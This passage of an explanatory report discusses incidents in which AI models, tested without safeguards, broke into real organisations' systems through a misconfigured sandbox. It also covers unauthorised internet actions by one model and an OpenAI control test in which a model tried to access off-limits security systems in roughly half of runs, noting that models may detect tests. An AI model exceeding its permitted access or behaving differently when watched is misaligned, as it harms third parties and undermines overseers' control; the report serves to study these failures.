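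Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that three of its models had broken into systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, were doing security exercises run with Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

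In September, Anthropic said the models had been working without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests, and that their instructions described a simulation without internet access. By then the company had counted four incidents, according to *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026). In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

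A successful intrusion can be interpreted without a false-positive rate. The incidents show that skills measured in exercises can carry over to at least some real systems, even when nobody has prepared the target. They are weak evidence of how often a model would succeed. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but in most of those runs the model may have had no working connection or no reason to leave its assigned target. The incidents also don't show how a model would fare against a well-defended organisation.

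McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, considers the intrusions more about a failure of containment than about attackers, and argues that familiar security measures still determine the outcome. This is a reasonable reading of how the accidents happened, but better isolation would have prevented the intrusions without making the models less capable.

After the July incident, OpenAI tested whether a model would repeat the behaviour. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible, and added security systems that the model was not supposed to attack. It is a control for misconduct, in which the right response is to leave those systems alone. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access them in 56% of the tests (48% according to OpenAI's launch post), while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would behave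 reliably elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test.
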